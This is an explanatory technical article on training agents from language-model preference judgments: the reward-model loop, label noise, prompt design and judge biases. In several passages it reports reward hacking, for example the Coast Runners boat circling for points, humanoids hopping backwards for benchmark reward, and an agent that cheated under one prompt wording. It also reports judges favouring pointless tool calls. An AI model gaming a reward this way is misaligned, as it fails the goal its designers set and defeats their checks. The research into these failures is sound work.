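# Using language models as preference judges for reinforcement learning from agent behaviour

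## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot, or a language model that uses tools. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment changes in response. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, which today is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the ordered record of every observation and action in one run, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. In the textbook setup, the environment also returns a number called the reward after each action, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

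Preference-based reinforcement learning removes the need to write a program that computes the reward. Instead, a judge compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns from a few hundred or a few thousand such choices. The first judges were people, but since 2023 researchers have also used language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

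### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

A reward that matches the goal exactly tends to be hard to learn from. Suppose a robot earns 1 for opening a door and 0 for anything else. An untrained robot may try thousands of times without opening it, and because every attempt earns 0, the algorithm cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Experts therefore replace such sparse rewards with dense ones, which give credit along the way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observes that experts typically find these dense rewards by ad hoc trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same practice among builders of self-driving agents. The teams behind eight publications described how they chose their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory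 policy.

Rewarding an agent for intermediate progress can lead to reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the reward but fails at what the designer meant to measure. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent played the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. With that extra reward, the best policy was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly (DeepMind, 2020).

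Ten years later, the rewards that ship with robotics benchmarks have the same weakness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined 67 trained policies for a simulated humanoid meant to walk or crawl. Nine of them earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted humanoids reached comparable reward, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. Someone who could not write a formula for a good walk would still have spotted the problem at once. Preference-based learning relies on this ability to recognise good behaviour without defining it.

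### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks and gave it the form that later systems still follow. Alongside the policy they trained a reward model, a second network that turns any observation and action into a number. The two networks improve together:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
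2. The system cuts segments out of those trajectories and sends pairs of them to the judge. One such call is a query.
3. The judge returns a preference label: the first is better, the second is better, or neither.
4. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the reward model's reward as it can, and the cycle begins again with fresh trajectories.

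People need to label only a small part of the agent's behaviour, because the reward model can score the rest. In the 2017 experiments people saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored all of it. The judges were mostly contractors, who compared video clips one or two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on each pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 of their labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human labels some agents did well, but the one playing Q\*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also used 900 queries and less than an hour of a person's time to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function.

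Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring each one. On the robotics tasks, comparisons also made the reward model easier to train, because the size of the true rewards varied so much that predicting them directly worked badly. On Atari, where the rewards had been clipped to a common size, neither format was consistently better.

### From labels to numbers

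The judge's output is a verdict and the reward model's output is a number, so the fitting step needs a formula that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A, and $R_B$ for the sum over segment B. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

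The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so sums of 3 and 2 give the same probability as sums of 103 and 102. Elo ratings in chess similarly predict who wins from the difference between two players' ratings. The labels therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues normalised the reward model's output to an average of zero before training the policy on it.

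Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the actual labels as probable as possible. The standard measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

The label sets the two weights. If the judge prefers A, then $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$; if it prefers B, the values swap. If the label is "neither", both weights are one half.

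If the rewards in two segments currently sum to 3 and 2, the formula gives $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the label favours the first segment, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if it favours the second. Training widens the gap between the two sums after the first label and narrows it after the second, in proportion to the prediction error, which is 0.27 for the first label and 0.73 for the second. A "neither" label gives a loss of 0.81. That loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two sums are equal, so training on this label brings them closer together.

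"Neither" is therefore informative, and it is the wrong label when a judge cannot tell how two behaviours compare. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a separate answer for each case. An answer of "equally good" entered the loss as a target of one half for each behaviour, and the system discarded pairs that a contractor marked as impossible to compare. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses the same half-and-half target when a language model finds two observations equivalent.

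The procedure assumes that the judge's objective takes the form of a numerical reward and that a neural network can approximate it, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Deciphered*, a critical review of how developers train language models on human feedback. Using an unweighted sum of rewards also assumes that the judge does not care when in a segment the good part happens. The formula implies that a judge almost never errs on an easy pair, whereas people press the wrong button at some constant rate however easy the pair is. A single wrong label on a pair whose sums differ by 10 would produce a loss of 10 and could distort the whole fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random. The predicted probability then never falls below 5%, and no single label can produce a loss above 3.0.

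### Labelling before training or during it

Labelling can be offline, using a fixed collection of behaviour labelled before the agent trains, or online, using the agent's own new behaviour labelled during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models trained on human preferences.

Offline labelling is simpler because the judge labels the collection once and the reward model then stays fixed. But a policy changes as it learns and soon reaches situations that the collection doesn't contain. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the beginning of training, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. This result is good evidence against labelling only early, clumsy play, but weaker evidence against labelling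 a broad collection gathered in advance, such as the one used by Motif, a 2023 system for the dungeon game NetHack.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addresses two problems with online labelling. First, an untrained agent moves at random, so comparisons of its early behaviour teach the reward model little. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the judge has more varied behaviour to compare. Second, the reward model keeps changing, so rewards stored with old experience become outdated. PEBBLE recalculates all of them after every update, which lets it keep reusing that experience. With 1,400 labels, it matched an agent trained on the true reward on simulated walking and running tasks. The researchers also found that a two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's own reward achieved the maximum score using only one leg, but walked on both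 after 200 queries to a person.

### Scripted teachers

People labelled those 200 queries and a few similar demonstrations. The rest of PEBBLE's labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that has access to the true task reward, adds it up over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. The agent never receives the reward itself. Scripted teachers label instantly and for free, and they give experimenters a standard for correct labels. Label accuracy is the share of a judge's labels that agree with a reference, usually a scripted teacher or human experts.

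*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated teacher with human failings, because one that never errs is a poor stand-in for a real judge. The teacher can choose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, give more weight to the end of a segment than the start, or flip a label by mistake. It can also call a tie when the segments' total rewards are close, and skip a pair when neither segment contains anything worth rewarding. Agents often did badly when the teacher gave wrong labels, even at a mistake rate of 10%. Ties and skips did not cause this harm, and on a hard four-legged walking task, agents learned better from a teacher that used them than from one that made a correct choice on every pair. This suggests that a judge's answer of "neither" is more useful than a guess.

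A scripted teacher labels comparisons using a hand-written reward, so its labels are limited by the quality of that reward. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared scripted labels with human ones and found cases in a maze task where people took account of the agent's direction and the script did not. A flawed reward can also lower the measured accuracy of language-model judges. In a simulated landing task in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the judges were essentially perfect when one of the two landers had crashed. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the hand-written reward only 62–66% of the time, although their preference was reasonable given the stated goal.

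### Group-relative training

Group-relative training has become common for agents that are themselves language models, and it does not require a reward model. It samples several trajectories for the same task and rewards each by how it compares with the rest of its group. The best-known version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's mean score from each trajectory's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment*, 2025). A judge's comparisons can supply the scores. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a language model compares every pair in a group of four, and a trajectory earns 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie. Trajectories with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins would then receive about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training makes the actions in the first two more likely and those in the others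 less likely.

### From human judges to language models

Language models entered this history in 2023, at first as judges of single episodes rather than pairs. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, a model many generations behind today's. Their prompt described the task, the user's objective and one episode, and asked whether the agent's behaviour met the objective. A yes became a reward of 1 and a no a reward of 0. They tested this on a game about splitting a sum of money, two-player matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a negotiation over books, hats and balls. GPT-3's answers were right 91%, 61% and 90% of the time on average, respectively. The resulting agents were 90%, 88% and 80% accurate, compared with 100%, 100% and 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

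Early in training almost every episode fails, and comparing two failed episodes can show which was better, while a yes-or-no verdict on each cannot. Motif had a language model compare pairs of game messages. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini and gave it robot trajectories written out as text. By October 2026 the method had also been used on physical robots. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used preference labels from a vision-language model to teach a Mobile ALOHA robot three manipulation tasks, with all the learning done on the robot itself.

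### Other uses of a language model in training

Language models can also help train an agent in ways that are easy to confuse with judging, such as writing the reward as code. *Eureka* (2023) had GPT-4 write the code and revise it after each round of training. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one suite of simulated robots and on 15 of 20 in another. Writing reward code requires variables that a program can read, a training run to test each candidate and, usually, the environment's source code, whereas a preference judge needs none of these. In the Eureka run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes, a single round involved training eight policies for a million steps each.

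Another approach is to score behaviour by its similarity to a written goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors in a shared space, and took the cosine similarity between the current image and the goal sentence as the reward. This method needs a goal that a single image can show, whereas a judge can compare whole stretches of movement. Tu and colleagues point out that a still image of a robot arm near an object does not show whether the arm is approaching or moving away.

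Finally, the language model can be the policy. Chaudhari and colleagues describe text generation this way, with the text so far as the state and the next token, the word or word fragment that the model adds, as the action. A policy has to choose a good action at every step, while a judge only has to recognise the better of two results afterwards, and only for a sample of them. This difference is large in fast environments. Zheng and colleagues' NetHack agents took up to 30,000 steps a second, and the language model typically labelled no more than 0.04% of their observations.

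## What the judge is shown and what it is asked

A language model can compare two behaviours only after a program has turned them into text or images. The policy still acts on its usual observations, such as a game map or the position of a robot's arm. The judge receives only the text or images, so a detail they leave out cannot affect the preference label, however capable the judge is.

### Turning behaviour into text or images

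The simplest way to describe an agent's behaviour in text is to use text that the environment already produces. NetHack displays a short message on about 10–20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) treated each message as a caption for the moment it appeared. The judge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, compared these captions in pairs. It was not given the map or the agent's health or actions.

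A caption omits much of what is happening in the game. "You hit it." does not reveal what the agent hit or whether the agent is about to die. Most screens have no caption at all, so the judge often cannot distinguish an agent heading for the stairs from one walking in circles. But a caption can also point to what comes next. "The door opens." was among the messages that earned the highest reward, and rewarding it means the agent does not have to discover that doors lead somewhere useful. An agent trained only on the judge's preferences reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, so the captions evidently contained enough information for that task. Few environments print such messages, though Zheng and colleagues suggest that a captioning model could in principle supply them.

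Tu and colleagues gave the judge positions as numbers. They used MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. For each of ten consecutive steps, the judge receives the x, y and z coordinates of the arm's tip, the object it has to touch and the target. This list shows movement, which a still image cannot, but it leaves out rotation, shape and contact. The query for the button-pressing task also omits how far the gripper is open. The simulator reports exact positions, whereas a physical robot would have to estimate them, for example from calibrated cameras.

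A program can also condense a whole run into a sentence or two. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world games. In one game the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. Fixed rules turn each run into a summary of whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it took and how often it dropped the key. The example in the prompt describes a run in which the agent succeeded in 500 steps and dropped the key 67 times. Agents trained on the judge's preferences converged after about 50,000 steps, while agents trained on the game's own reward, which is zero for every failed run, needed more than twice as many.

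A summary is limited because the person who writes its rules decides in advance which facts matter. In LLM4PG, two runs with the same outcome, length and number of dropped keys look identical to the judge, whatever else happened in them. The reward model also receives only those three numbers, so a short formula could have expressed the same preferences.

LLM4PG shows that a user can add a constraint in plain language. Shen and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for the agent to drop the key exactly three times, with numbers closer to three being better. The trained agents came close to three drops while still opening the door. A conventional method that penalised the squared difference from three gave similar but slightly worse results. Because this constraint was easy to write as a formula, the experiment offers little evidence about constraints that are hard to write that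 way.

Some behaviour is hard to describe in words or coordinates. A half-folded cloth, for instance, has no single position. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave a vision-language model one image from each of two behaviours and asked which was closer to the goal. Its seven tasks included folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. On all but the cloth task, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on labels from a scripted teacher. The cloth images were also difficult for Gemini-Pro, the judge for the other tasks, so the researchers used GPT-4V instead.

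Judging from a single image works only if the image shows how well the task is going. Wang and colleagues made the images from their MetaWorld tasks easier to judge by rendering the robot arm transparent, so that the judge could focus on the drawer or ball. However, the judge then cannot see what the arm is doing.

When Tu and colleagues ran the same method on the drawer task with the arm visible, the robot learned to find the handle but almost never pulled the drawer open. They suggest that a pair of still images contains too little information about movement. However, they also randomised the starting positions, which the original experiment had kept fixed, so the lack of information about movement may not be the only cause.

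Showing the judge several frames from each segment is a compromise between showing one image and showing a full video. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the first, middle and last frames. They considered one frame too little to represent the agent's behaviour, and 30 frames made each query much slower. They chose three after preliminary experiments but published no numbers for the alternatives.

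Their main comparison does not settle the question either. Their agents succeeded 70% of the time on average across four MetaWorld tasks, against 62% for Wang and colleagues' method, but both methods learned from the same three-frame labels, so the difference reflects how each method used them. Three frames can also miss important events. If a robot grasps a banana, drops it and picks it up again between two frames, the judge cannot detect the drop.

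The behaviour of language model agents needs much less translation. When such an agent uses tools, its actions are already text, such as a search query or a command, and so is most of what the tools return. A judge can read the full log, but the log may still be incomplete. For example, if a command overwrites a file and prints nothing, the log shows the command but not what the file used to contain.

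The main difficulty with full logs is their length. Kwon and colleagues showed GPT-3 whole episodes, but their games were short. Klissarov and colleagues considered whole episodes impractical for long tasks because the judge could process only a limited amount of text at once (its context length). Newer models can process far more, but each additional page makes a query more expensive.

### The NetHack prompt, piece by piece

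Zheng and colleagues took their prompt for ranking NetHack messages unchanged from Motif, and they print it in full. It has seven parts, followed by the two messages to be ranked.

1. **The role.** A system message, which sets a model's general behaviour before the actual request, describes the model as a "helpful and honest judge" of NetHack play. It also asks the model not to share false information. Klissarov and colleagues found that this wording kept the judge focused on the actual messages, whereas some other prompts led it to invent events.

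2. **Background knowledge.** The judge first writes down what it knows about NetHack, including the goal of the game. A message of three or four words has little meaning without the rules, and this step puts the rules on the page before the judge reaches a verdict. It only helps if the model knows the game. When Klissarov and colleagues asked two models about NetHack, Llama 2 gave a detailed and largely accurate account, while the older FLAN-T5 XXL called it a first-person shooter.

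3. **The preference.** One sentence tells the judge to prefer agents that maximize the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. A user who wants different behaviour changes this sentence and can leave the rest alone.

4. **An analysis of each message.** The judge explains what each message means, "strictly using information from the descriptions" and its knowledge of the game. This is another guard against invented events. The prompt also mentions that a description may be empty, so that a blank does not look like an error.

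5. **A comparison.** The judge then weighs the two messages against each other. Without this step it could describe both correctly and still not explain why one is better.

6. **The verdict, in a fixed format.** The judge names the message that is most likely to lead to progress by writing "best_description" and then 1 or 2. The fixed format lets a program find the answer at the end of several paragraphs. Asking about likely progress also lets the judge give credit for opening a door before anyone knows what is behind it.

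7. **Permission to answer "None".** Many pairs contain two uninformative messages, and a forced choice between them would be a guess.

The background, analysis and comparison steps all make the judge write before it gives a verdict, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Each token the judge writes depends on the text before it, so a verdict at the end can draw on the analysis. If the verdict came first, the analysis could only justify a choice the judge had already made.

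### Two prompts for robots

Tu and colleagues' prompt for the button-pressing task has a similar opening. It gives the judge the role of a robot trajectory evaluator, states the goal in one sentence and explains what each list of coordinates means. The judge is then shown two trajectories and asked two questions. It must first say whether the trajectories differ at all in how well they achieve the goal, and explain its answer. It must then say which one does better, replying 1 or 2, or 0 if it is unsure or sees no significant difference.

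Asking about differences first is useful because an untrained robot rarely does anything that resembles the task. This order lets the judge conclude that the two trajectories are about equally bad, whereas asking straight away which is better implies that one of them is.

One query that Tu and colleagues print shows how difficult such pairs can be. Neither arm gets close to the button. The first starts 0.36 units away and ends 0.39 away, while the second starts 0.51 away and ends 0.49 away. The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the second because that arm was moving in the right direction, and it gave the same verdict when the researchers swapped the order. Someone who looked only at the final distance would have chosen the first. The researchers asked the judge which trajectory does better at achieving the goal, and that wording supports either answer.

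Small flaws and additions in this prompt may not matter much. The prompt gives the range of all coordinates as 0 to 1, although its example contains negative ones. When Tu and colleagues added a sample answer for the judge to imitate, label accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 71.8%.

Wang and colleagues split the judgment into two calls to a vision-language model. In the first, the model receives both images and the goal, and describes and compares the images in its own words. The second call repeats the questions, includes the model's answer and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if there is no discernible difference. This call needs no images, so a text-only model could handle it, although they used the same model for both.

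They tested this two-call design against a single call that asked for the label directly. Agents trained on the single-call labels did worse on three of the four tasks. This supports letting the judge analyse before it answers, but the analysis may not need a separate call. The NetHack prompt gets both the analysis and the label from one call, and none of these experiments compared the two arrangements. Luu and colleagues kept the two calls and changed the first so that the judge discusses each of the three frames.

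Wang and colleagues also tried asking the judge to score each image between 0 and 1 instead of giving a preference. Agents trained on the scores did worse on all seven tasks. In the drawer task the learned reward stayed at zero throughout, probably because the judge had given most images a score of zero.

Every task used the same template, with only the description of the goal changed. For a task in which the robot sweeps a cube into a hole, the goal was to minimize the distance between the cube and the hole. Agents trained on the judge's labels did better on this task than agents trained on labels from the benchmark's own reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's reward is at fault, because it gives credit for grasping the cube, which the robot does not need to do.

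### From the judge's answer to a stored label

The judge's answer to the NetHack prompt is several paragraphs long, but reward training uses only the verdict. Klissarov and colleagues extract the verdict with a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that looks for "best description" followed by 1, 2 or "none". The pattern ignores capitalization and allows for different punctuation or an extra word, so it would also accept "the best description is 2".

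If the search finds nothing, the program continues the conversation and asks for the verdict again, listing the three permitted answers. If the second attempt also fails, the program discards the pair. For most versions of the prompt, the response rate was around 90%. In another 5–10% of pairs, the two messages are identical, often because both are blank. The program records these as ties without querying the judge.

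An answer of "None" is harder to interpret because the prompts described here use it for both "equally good" and "impossible to compare", which Christiano and colleagues kept separate. Motif records the answer as a tie, while Wang and colleagues discard the pair.

The wording of the answer format can introduce errors. Shen and colleagues tell the judge to return 0 if the first trajectory is better and 1 otherwise, and then to return 2 if they are equal. Taken literally, these instructions allow either 1 or 2 for a tie. If the judge answered 1, the program would record the tie as a win for the second trajectory and could not detect the error.

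Zheng and colleagues use a separate prompt to label one message at a time as helpful or unhelpful. The judge must write FOO for a helpful message and BAR for any other, inside a marked field. This avoids another possible error, since a program that searched for the word "helpful" could find it in the judge's analysis instead of its verdict.

Two examples from Klissarov and colleagues show the whole process. In the first, the program draws these messages from its collection:

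- Message 1: "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm."
- Message 2: "It's solid stone."

The messages differ, so the program inserts them into the prompt and sends it to Llama 2. The judge's response starts by describing the goal of the game as descending through the dungeon to retrieve the Amulet of Yendor from the lowest level. According to the response, the staircase may lead deeper into the dungeon and the helmet could help in combat, while the second message shows no sign of progress. The response ends with "best_description" and the number 1.

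The program finds the 1 and stores it as the label, along with the first and second observations. The judge's reasoning is not used again. Training the reward model on this pair raises its reward for finding the staircase and helmet relative to its reward for the message "It's solid stone.", which appears when the agent walks into a wall.

The judge's reasoning is wrong here, because "a staircase up" in NetHack leads away from the Amulet. The label is still reasonable, since finding a helmet is better than walking into a wall, but the stored record doesn't include the faulty reasoning. Reading a sample of the judge's full answers can reveal mistakes like this one that don't show in the labels.

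The second example pairs a blank message with "It's solid stone." The judge found no evidence of progress in either and answered "None", which the program stored as a tie. The judge added that the comparison would have been easier with the agent's surroundings, inventory and dungeon level, all of which the game records but the captions leave out.

### Steering the agent with one sentence

A user can change what the agent learns by changing the preference sentence in the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues tested this with three alternative sentences, each specifying what the judge should prefer and what it should never prefer. For each one, the judge relabelled the same 500,000 pairs, and the researchers used the labels to train a new reward model and new agents. They compared these agents with agents whose judge had received no preference sentence.

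| Agent | Preferred behaviour | Ruled out | Change in the preferred behaviour (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Collecting gold | Fighting, going downstairs | +106% gold (64% to 157%) |
| Descender | Going downstairs | Fighting, collecting gold | +17% descents (9% to 26%) |
| Monster Slayer | Fighting | Collecting gold, going downstairs | +150% kills (140% to 161%) |

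All three agents moved in the intended direction, but the Descender changed much less than the others. One likely reason is that the judge's prior knowledge of NetHack included that the goal involves going down, so it would have favoured descending even without instructions. A preference sentence changes judgements less when the judge would already favour the same behaviour.

The judge also applied the instructions more broadly than a user might want. The Monster Slayer's prompt included a new instruction to seek combat, with no exception for pets. With this prompt, one of the messages that rose most in the ranking was the game's request for confirmation before attacking the little dog, the player's own pet. With the standard prompt, messages about harming a pet were among the least rewarded.

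Zheng and colleagues checked whether a judge takes account of the prohibitions as well as the preferences. They trained agents for two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. For comparison, they also tried a simpler reward based on how closely the words of each game message matched those of the goal. The two goals share most of their words, and the simpler reward produced two agents that behaved almost identically. When a language model labelled the messages instead, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat. The judge did have help from four labelled examples in its prompt, which the researchers relabelled for each goal.

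A preference sentence can also improve general play. Without one, Llama 2 had to judge play using what it had already learned about NetHack, and the resulting agents still performed well. Klissarov and colleagues found that adding the standard sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs significantly raised the agents' game score. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the sentence mentions the score, which the researchers also used to measure success.

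Users cannot always predict what a change in wording will do. Klissarov and colleagues also reworded the whole prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. The agents' game scores hardly changed, but on a different task the new wording determined whether the agent cheated.

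## When the judge is wrong or cannot decide

A judge can produce three kinds of bad preference label. A random error occurs when the judge picks the worse behaviour and nothing about the behaviours predicts the mistake. A systematic error follows a pattern, such as favouring whichever agent made more tool calls. An empty verdict is a confident choice when there is no basis for preferring either behaviour, such as when two robot arms both drift far from the target button.

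More labels average out the judge's random errors but reinforce its systematic ones, and the reward model learns little or nothing from labels on pairs that give the judge no basis for a preference. A single figure for label accuracy does not separate these three cases.

### Random errors shrink the reward

Suppose an error-free judge would prefer A to B with probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $e$. A label can favour A because the judge preferred A and the label survived, or because the judge preferred B and the label flipped. The observed preference for A is therefore

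$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.3$, this gives 0.62. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that matches a preference $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the gap falls from 1.39 with clean labels to 0.49 with noisy ones.

$q - \tfrac12$ has the same sign as $p - \tfrac12$ because $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, and $1-2e$ is positive whenever fewer than half the labels flip. If exactly half flip, the labels carry no information. Formal work usually assumes error rates below this limit. For example, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows a different error rate for each of the two answers but keeps both below 0.5.

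A smaller gap takes more labels to detect. In the example, the share of labels favouring A is 12 points above one half instead of 30, so it takes about nine times as many labels to establish with the same confidence that A is better. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend under study persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons for the trend to show clearly when labels are noisy.

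Real judges rarely err at the same rate on every pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers who make more mistakes when two written answers have similar scores. With the default setting, a labeller is right 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 98% when they differ by 4.

The damage from a given rate of labelling errors depends on where the errors fall and on the learning method. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* tested several kinds of noise on a simulated lunar lander, each flipping about 25% of labels. With a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, the final return was 262 with clean labels, 258 when the errors fell mainly on near-ties, and 70 when they fell evenly on all pairs. A variant with an additional network, which learns from the same comparisons how promising each situation is, still reached 259 with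 evenly spread errors.

### Systematic errors can reverse it

Suppose agent A answers a question directly, while agent B makes several pointless searches and then gives the same answer. The true reward gap is 1.39 in A's favour, but the judge is biased towards visible effort and adds 2 to B's reward for the searches. Its labels then reflect a gap of 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so it prefers A only 35% of the time, and the reward model learns that B is better. More labels would only make the estimate of −0.61 more precise. The labels combine the judge's bias with the user's goal, so the reward model cannot separate the two.

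*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this "effort bias" in real judges. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories from language model agents that use tools. When the available tools could not help with a task, judges often marked down a direct answer and favoured unnecessary tool calls. Judges also gave credit for retrying after an error even when the agent had repeated the failed call unchanged. When a user changed a request midway, weak judges tended to reward the agent that completed the original plan. These errors recur from task to task, so a policy can learn the behaviour they reward.

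Asking the judge several times does not help on pairs it usually gets wrong. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for training robots, queries each judge repeatedly with the trajectories in shuffled order and takes a majority vote. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. On pairs where it is right only 30% of the time, the same vote is right 16% of the time.

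High overall accuracy can hide a class of pairs that the judge usually gets wrong. If a judge is right on 95% of the pairs outside that class and 30% of the pairs in it, and the class makes up a tenth of all pairs, its overall accuracy is 88.5%. The reward learned from its judgments still favours the worse behaviour in that class.

### Pairs with nothing to choose between

Online labelling produces many empty pairs, because an agent at the start of training does almost nothing useful. Tu and colleagues call this problem query ambiguity. When they simply replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini on the button-pressing task, the model's labels agreed with the teacher's only 58.2% of the time on average, and the policy stayed poor throughout training.

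The RL-SaLLM-F method adds two remedies. The first is a double check, in which the program asks the judge about each pair twice, with the trajectories in opposite orders, and keeps the label only if both answers name the same trajectory. This raised label accuracy to 64.8%. The policy improved but still did not learn the task.

The second remedy gives the reward model better trajectories to learn from. After labelling a pair, the judge writes an imagined trajectory as a list of coordinates, in which the arm starts where it did in the better of the two real trajectories, moves smoothly to the object and pushes it to its target. A program checks the length and format, then stores the imagined trajectory as preferred to the real one, without querying the judge again. The imagined movement need not be physically possible, because the reward model only scores positions and the policy never has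 to copy the movement.

With both remedies, label accuracy rose to 72.3%, counting only the judge's verdicts on real pairs. The model and the labelling prompt had not changed. Tu and colleagues attribute the rise to the policy, which produced more varied behaviour as it improved, making the pairs easier for the judge to compare. Label accuracy therefore depends on both the judge and the pairs, so a figure from one stage of training may not hold at another.

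They repeated the measurement on four tasks, removing one component at a time. Each figure averages five training runs.

| Version | Button Press | Door Open | Door Unlock | Handle Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 65.2% | 71.7% | 67.7% |
| No double check | 63.1% | 60.1% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| No imagined trajectories | 64.8% | 60.6% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Training on imagined trajectories only | 62.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 57.7% |
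| *Pairs discarded by the full method* | *36.7%* | *37.9%* | *34.1%* | *37.4%* |

Agents trained without imagined trajectories had low success rates. Those trained only on imagined trajectories often improved quickly but then became unstable. Across eight tasks, the full method did about as well overall as PEBBLE with a scripted teacher, though it learned more slowly on some.

That result is surprising for labels with an error rate of around 30%, since a 10% mistake rate often severely hurt the agents' performance in *B-Pref*. The imagined pairs partly explain it, and many of the "errors" may also have been harmless. The scripted teacher never labels a pair as a tie, and Tu and colleagues note that its choice between two similar trajectories may not match what a person or a language model would consider better.

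Imagined trajectories add another risk, because the program assumes that they are better than the real ones. In MetaWorld, this assumption was mostly correct according to the benchmark's own reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on ManiSkill, a benchmark whose tasks have many more variables, and found that it struggled early in training. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing good low-level trajectories for such tasks. If imagined trajectories are often worse than the real ones, they add a systematic error to the preference labels.

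PRIMT avoids the assumption. Before training starts, a language model writes short programs that move the robot, and running them from varied starting positions produces a set of plausible attempts. The judges compare these attempts with the agent's own behaviour and may prefer either. They gave fewer undecided verdicts when these attempts were included. On the two tasks where the researchers removed the attempts, agents learned more slowly at first but reached a similar level of performance in the end.

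### Discard or record a tie

When the two answers disagree, the program could keep the pair and label it half-and-half, as it would for two equally good behaviours. Tu and colleagues tried this and found that discarding such pairs made training the reward model more efficient. They explain that early in training the judge often invented differences between trajectories it could not tell apart, and that keeping those pairs harmed the reward model.

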